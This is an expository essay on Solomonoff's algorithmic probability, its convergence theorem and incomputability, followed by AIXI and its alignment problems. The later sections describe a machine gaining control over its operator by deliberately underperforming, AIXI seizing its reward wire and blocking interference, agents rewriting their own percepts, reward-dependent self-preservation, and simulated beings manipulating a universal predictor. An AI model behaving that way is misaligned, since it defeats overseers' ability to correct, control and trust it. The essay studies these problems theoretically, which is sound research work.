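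Kolmogorov also told his student Leonid Levin about Solomonoff's papers. Levin found their informality hard to digest, but he had been developing a framework that repaired the definition. Solomonoff's first version used markers to show the machine where its input ended, which caused much of the trouble with infinite sums. In the cleaner version, published in 1970, the machine reads random bits one at a time and prints symbols it can't later change, which eliminates the infinite sums. Levin also proved that the resulting distribution M dominates every computable distribution P, which means M(x) ≥ C × P(x) for all strings x, where C is a positive constant that depends on P but not on x.

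It bothered Solomonoff that, under the new definition, the probabilities of x0 and x1 can add up to less than the probability of x. This happens because some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything else. If the earlier example also had a 6-bit program of this kind, with a weight of 4/256, the total would be 15/256. The next symbol would be 0 with probability 10/15 and 1 with probability 1/15, and there would be no next symbol with probability 4/15. Solomonoff preferred to rescale the probabilities of 0 and 1 to add up to 1, which gives 10/11 and 1/11 again. He argued about this for years with Levin and the logician Robert Solovay, because one can approximate the original M from below, which is mathematically convenient, but not the rescaled version.

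### The convergence theorem of 1978

Levin's inequality gave Solomonoff what the 1964 papers lacked, a proof that the method predicts well. Suppose that some source generates a sequence of 0s and 1s, and that a computer could calculate the source's probabilities. At each step, take the difference between the true probability of a 1 and the probability given by the universal predictor, and square it. Add up these squares over the whole sequence, however long. On average, the total is at most

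(ln 2 / 2) × K

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the source. For K = 100 the bound is about 34.7.

The proof starts from the fact that the universal predictor gives every string at least about 2⁻ᴷ times its true probability. The logarithm of the ratio of true to predicted probability therefore never exceeds K ln 2. The average of that logarithm equals the sum, over all steps, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. At each step the divergence is at least twice the squared error, so the squared errors add up to at most half of K ln 2.

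A bound of 34.7 allows an error of 0.5 at about 139 steps, or 0.1 at about 3,470. Because the sequence is infinite, the errors must approach zero. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence with the binary digits of π in the even positions and random digits in the odd ones. The predictor has no information about π, yet the probability it gives the correct digit approaches 1 at even positions and 1/2 at odd ones.

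The guarantee has limits. It doesn't specify when the errors will occur, and nobody can normally know K. If the source suddenly becomes more complicated, as when questions about algebra give way to questions about linguistics, K rises and large errors are possible again. Most importantly, the source has to be computable. The sequence itself may be random, as with a fair coin, but there must be a program that calculates the probabilities behind it, and without one there is no bound. (Solomonoff's proof was for the rescaled version of M. Péter Gács later proved a similar result for the original, with a larger constant.)

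Vitányi concludes in *A General System for Machine Learning* that Solomonoff partially solved the old problem of finding a valid prior for Bayes' theorem, since one universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions. The solution is only partial because nobody can calculate the universal distribution exactly.

### Incomputability and the return to training sequences

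To calculate the probability of x, one would have to know which programs will eventually print it, but Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. A program that has printed half of x and then nothing for a year may be stuck in a loop, or it may print the rest tomorrow. One can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each program's weight when it prints x. The total never falls and gets arbitrarily close to the true value, but there is no general way to tell how close it is.

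Solomonoff argued that incomputability is "not a bug, it's a feature!" because any computable method of prediction misses some regularities and will never find them, even with unlimited time. He was right that no computable method can be complete, in the sense of eventually succeeding on every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor and always prints the symbol to which it gives the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor is badly wrong at every step.

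Solomonoff also maintained that incomputability did not limit practical prediction, because one can use the best approximation available in the time allowed. This is harder to accept, because the convergence theorem applies to the ideal predictor, and its error bound doesn't cover a program that stops searching after an hour. The theory has nevertheless led to practical methods. Jorma Rissanen credited Solomonoff's work as the basis for his minimum description length principle, which restricts the search to a manageable class of models and picks the one that gives the shortest description of the data.

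Solomonoff found his own way of approximating the ideal after Levin moved to Boston in 1978 and they became friends. In 1973 Levin had announced a general search method for problems whose solutions are easy to check. The method runs all programs in parallel, giving each a share of computing time proportional to its prior probability. If a program of probability p needs time t to find and check a solution, the search succeeds within about t/p. When t is one second, the search would succeed within 1,024 seconds (17 minutes) for a 10-bit program but could take 34 years for a 30-bit program.

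Solomonoff called the ratio t/p the conceptual jump size of a solution, and saw that a teacher could reduce it. After the machine solves an easy problem, it assigns short codes to the concepts that worked. If these codes cut the 30-bit solution to 12 bits, the search takes a little over an hour. This approach kept the 1956 programme but gave it a better theory of utility and a way to measure the "logical jumps" between lessons. The machine still built new concepts from successful old ones. It assigned an untried combination the product of its parts' probabilities, much as the December appendix had multiplied their utilities.

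In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, Solomonoff applied the search to two broad classes of problem. One was inverting machines, exactly as McCarthy had posed the problem in his talk. The other was finding the best solution within a time limit, such as designing a car in six months.

The results were modest compared with the theory. Solomonoff admitted in 2002 that the simple form of the search was practical only for very small problems. He spent many years developing training sequences, mostly for the language of arithmetic expressions, close to where the 1956 machine began. In the 1990s he also started a company to predict stock prices with his methods, but gave it up because, he said, "convergence was not fast enough".

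## The universal prior in AIXI and alignment theory

### Solomonoff on powerful machines

Solomonoff's research report for spring 1967 deals mainly with the mathematics of prediction, but one section is titled "The Problem of the Ambitious Subordinate". According to Dowe (2013), in the memorial volume *Algorithmic Probability and Friends*, the section concerns a machine that might gain control over its operator, for example by deliberately performing below its ability. Solomonoff called the dangers "very serious". He wanted many people to think about them in advance, because he expected artificial intelligence to arrive suddenly. In his abstract, he mentions a remedy for the case of machines but does not describe it, nor does Dowe.

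In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) tried to estimate when such machines would arrive. He listed milestones from A, the Dartmouth workshop, to G, a machine many times as capable as all computer scientists together. The bottleneck was milestone B, a general theory of problem solving, which he thought would most likely take 2 to 25 years. Machines that could improve themselves and read English might follow five or ten years later, and human-level problem solving in several fields a few years after that. Within roughly another ten years, people could build ten thousand copies.

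For the last step he used a small growth model. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers.

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

In the first equation, money buys researchers, and in the second, more researchers make computing get cheaper faster. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that x would double every four years if the community stayed the same size. Because the community grows, the doubling time shrinks, and c becomes infinite at a finite date, which he called the "infinity point". This takes about 11 years if the yearly budget would buy a tenth of the human community at the starting price, and about 21 years if it would buy a hundredth.

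Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to ten thousand human brains would cost $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year after that would put the infinity point at about 2036. He knew that an infinity usually means the equations no longer hold, so he predicted only that growth over those 11 years would be at least a hundredfold. He called the continued exponential fall in costs the critical assumption. The model also assumes that progress stays proportional to the number of researchers, however hard the remaining problems become. In the abstract of his 2006 talk at Dartmouth's fiftieth-anniversary conference, he wrote that he would be "much surprised" if the singularity, the point at which AI drives its own progress, took as much as 20 years.

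In the 1985 paper, Solomonoff also hoped that intelligent machines would forecast the results of social policies, but he saw that publishing a forecast can change what happens. Several different forecasts may each come true if published, including one in which many people are hurt and another in which nobody is. He suggested giving the predictor "ethical guidelines" for choosing among them, or having a person decide which to publish. Either way, choosing a forecast means choosing an outcome. The 1964 theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes that predictions don't affect the sequence being predicted.

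### Hutter's step from prediction to action

Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, extended the theory to decision making in a 2000 report and in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest that optimal intelligence may be nothing more than optimal induction combined with optimal decision making. Dowe notes that Solomonoff had already discussed using the theory to make decisions in the last section of the second part of his 1964 paper.

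Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, deals with its environment in steps. At step t it takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward, rₜ. The hypotheses are again programs for a universal machine, but they now take the agent's actions as input and print percepts. A possible history gets the weight

w(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−|q|)

where the sum runs over every program q that prints e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ. AIXI then chooses its next action as follows:

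```
aₜ = arg max  Σ  …  max  Σ  (rₜ + … + rₘ) × w(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)
         aₜ   eₜ    aₘ   eₘ
```

It is easiest to read the formula from right to left. The weight w is large if short programs produce the history. Past percepts are fixed at what AIXI actually received, so programs that contradict them drop out. The bracket is the total reward from now until step m, the horizon. The last Σ averages over the possible final percepts, and the "max" beside it picks the best final action. The alternation continues back to the present, so each planned action can depend on the percepts that come before it. Finally, "arg max" means the action that gives the highest result. (The weights don't add up to 1, but rescaling them would not change which action is best.)

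For example, suppose that AIXI can press a left or a right button and that only two programs fit its history, one 5 bits long and the other 7. In both, the left button always gives a reward of 1. The right button always gives 0 in the 5-bit program and 3 in the 7-bit one. The programs' weights, 1/32 and 1/128, give them probabilities of 80% and 20%. With one press remaining, AIXI presses left, because 1 is more than the 0.6 it can expect from the right button. With ten presses remaining, AIXI tries the right button first. If the reward is 0, it returns to the left button and gets 9 in total. If the reward is 3, it keeps pressing right and gets 30. The expected total is 13.2, compared with 10 for pressing left every time.

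A passive predictor would only predict that the right button probably gives no reward. AIXI also has a measure of success and can influence what it will observe, so it gathers evidence when it expects to gain more than it loses by doing so.

Nobody can run AIXI, because its weights, like Solomonoff's prior, are incomputable. Hutter defined a version that considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most time t, but it needs about t × 2ˡ time to choose each action. Joel Veness and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller class of models and estimated the averages by sampling. Their agent learned small games, including noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man.

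AIXI takes its predictor from Solomonoff's 1964 theory, as Levin later repaired it, and none of its machinery from the design of 1956 and 1957. The early machine built new patterns out of successful old ones, whereas AIXI starts with every program, each with a weight fixed by its length. The early machine also calculated its "utility" itself, so that quantity was not a forerunner of AIXI's reward.

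### A bad choice of machine

Alignment theory studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. AIXI is useful in this field because researchers can use it to prove results about a very capable agent, but some of those results reveal problems with AIXI itself.

A bad choice of universal machine causes a passive predictor only a limited amount of error, because data keep arriving and eliminate the wrong programs. AIXI's data, however, depend on its actions. Suppose that on another machine the program with the generous right button takes 17 bits instead of 7. The odds against that program are then 4,096 to 1, and trying the right button first has an expected total of only 9.005. AIXI therefore presses left ten times and never discovers its mistake. Testing the right button once would have a higher expected total than always pressing left if more than 2,048 presses remained.

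Jan Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that even a long horizon cannot make up for some choices of universal machine. For any computable policy, or rule for choosing actions, they construct a universal machine on which short programs give a reward of zero forever, called "hell", after any departure from that policy. AIXI follows the policy for as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. In the button example, if AIXI assigns a 90% probability to hell after the right button, that button is worth at most 0.3 per press on average, however many presses remain. AIXI therefore keeps pressing the left button and never sees any evidence against hell. Priors of this kind are usually called "dogmatic", and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes that one can choose the machine so that the prior is dogmatic.

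The result also undermines Shane Legg and Hutter's proposed definition of intelligence, which scores agents by their expected reward in all computable environments, giving simple environments the most weight. Leike and Hutter showed that, with a suitable universal machine, any computable agent can score close to the maximum. An AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum when scored with another.

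One reply is that nobody would choose such a machine by accident, since its designer has to write the threat of hell into it. This is plausible for the extreme cases, but no accepted definition of a "natural" machine would exclude the milder ones. A better reply is to change how the agent explores. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Leike and other colleagues of Hutter's proved in 2016 that such an agent eventually does about as well as possible from its current position in any computable environment. But if one of the buttons leads to hell, an agent that keeps exploring will probably press it, and all policies are equally good after that.

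### Seizing the reward

AIXI maximises the numbers that arrive on its reward channel, and its formula does not refer to people's reasons for sending them. Suppose a hospital rewards AIXI whenever a patient recovers. Some programs that fit this history give reward for recoveries, while others give it whenever the reward wire has a high voltage. Both kinds predict the same rewards until AIXI can tamper with the wire, when a single test would distinguish them. If reward depends on the voltage, AIXI's best plan is to keep the voltage high until the horizon and stop anyone from interfering. The longer the horizon, the more effort it is worth putting into preventing interference.

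Researchers call an agent's tampering with its own reward signal "wireheading", after experiments in which electrodes stimulated the reward centres of the brain. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied it by giving several AIXI-like agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own percepts. They argued that agents built to maximise reward, reach a goal or predict well would use the box, because they judge success by their percepts. The exception was an agent that seeks knowledge, because it would learn nothing new about the world from percepts it had written itself.

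The usual answer is to define the agent's goal over states of the world. An agent that wants patients to recover, and judges every plan by this present goal, gains nothing from a false signal, because the patients would still be ill. In his 2013 survey of the proposals, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy concluded that wireheading remained unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain capacity, although many people thought such machines would choose not to do it. AIXI poses a specific obstacle, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that have only their percepts in common, and no general method can find the patients inside each of them. The argument against reward maximisation is strong, but a goal defined over states of the world requires a way to identify those states, which the universal prior doesn't provide.

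### An agent outside its world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. AIXI acts on its environment from outside, and nothing in that environment can overwrite its policy. A real machine, by contrast, runs on hardware that people can switch off or reprogram. AIXI could learn that a falling anvil breaks computers, but none of its hypotheses allows the anvil to change how AIXI chooses its later actions.

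Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute divides the difficulty into two problems. The first is how an agent can infer from its senses a universe that contains and computes the agent itself. The second is how the agent can achieve goals in that universe.

AIXI can represent its own death in a limited way. As in Levin's version of the prior, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter interpreted the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Death brings no further rewards, so its value is zero. AIXI therefore avoids death if all rewards are positive and seeks it if they are all negative. Subtracting a constant from every reward can turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal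 one, even though it should not change which tasks the agent considers worth doing.

Other agents cause a more technical problem. AIXI's hypotheses cover all environments whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. AIXI itself is outside this class, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains, and so is any environment that contains another AIXI. If two AIXIs play a game, neither can consider the true hypothesis, so the guarantee that its predictions will converge no longer applies.

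Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way round this in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Will this program print 1 with a probability above p?", even when the program consults the oracle itself. A program could query the oracle about whether it will itself print 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle says. The oracle avoids a contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. If it says yes half the time, the program prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the random answers are allowed.

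A version of AIXI that uses such an oracle belongs to its own class of hypotheses, so it can model opponents of its own kind. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that such agents, if they explore by Thompson sampling, learn to play unknown games in approximate equilibrium, where none could gain much by changing its strategy alone. This solves the problem of the second AIXI. But each agent still treats its own policy as outside the world, so the problem of the falling anvil remains.

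*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) analyses "joint AIXI", which tries to remove the boundary between agent and environment by applying the universal prior to a single sequence of actions and percepts. Joint AIXI therefore predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and treats its actions as evidence about the world. Researchers had usually assumed that this simple approach fails but had not proved it, and the paper gives both positive and negative results. Problems could arise because Solomonoff's convergence theorem requires a computable source for the whole sequence, but here an incomputable agent chooses half of the symbols.

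*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also models agents that predict their own actions, in order to study games between similar agents. If two agents run nearly the same algorithm, each can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. They can then cooperate in ways that standard agents cannot, because standard agents treat their own choices as independent of everything else. The theory describes what consistent self-prediction would look like in ideal agents, but leaves open how to build a machine that does it.

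### Programs with inhabitants

Christiano's best-known criticism concerns only prediction, so it applies to Solomonoff's theory as well as to AIXI. He published it in 2016, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* restates it with more examples and discusses counter-arguments.

The prior includes every program, and some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws. Programs may run for any length of time, so intelligent beings could evolve in some of these universes. The beings might work out that people elsewhere are using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then arrange a conspicuous part of their universe to spell out the data those people have observed. A short program that simulates the universe and reads off that part would then predict correctly. The beings could later spell out something false, at a time they choose, to bring about a decision they want.

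Such elaborate programs could still be shorter than an honest one, because an honest program also has to describe a universe and then locate the camera or other sensor whose data it predicts, and that sensor may be hard to specify. The beings can put their message in a place that is easy to specify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laws of physics take 300 bits in both cases and that locating the sensor takes another 200, so the honest program has 500 bits. If the beings' message takes 50 bits to find and 100 more to distinguish from their other messages, their program has 450 bits and outweighs the honest one by a factor of 2⁵⁰. If distinguishing the message took 200 bits instead, the honest program would outweigh theirs by the same factor. The argument depends on such comparisons, and nobody knows how to calculate them.

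The convergence theorem gives some protection because it limits the total error. But it doesn't restrict when the errors occur, and the beings would save their errors for the predictions that matter most.

A better reply is that the beings would have to guess which universal machine the predictor uses and which decisions it informs, and would need a reason to care about a world they can't visit. A user can also change the prior so that it penalises long running times as well as long programs. Programs that don't involve the beings may also have to simulate a universe, so the penalty affects them too, but the beings' universe must also contain the computation that predicts ours. The argument is therefore a serious objection to trusting the unrestricted prior with important decisions, but a weaker one against predictors with limited computing time.

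All practical predictors are of the limited kind. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya, Tim Genewein and colleagues trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs for a universal machine. A network that predicts such data as well as possible approximates Solomonoff's predictor, since short programs appear most often in the sample. Larger networks did better, and some of what they learned carried over to sequences from other sources. The programs that produced the training data had strict limits on time and memory, so none of them could have simulated a universe with inhabitants.
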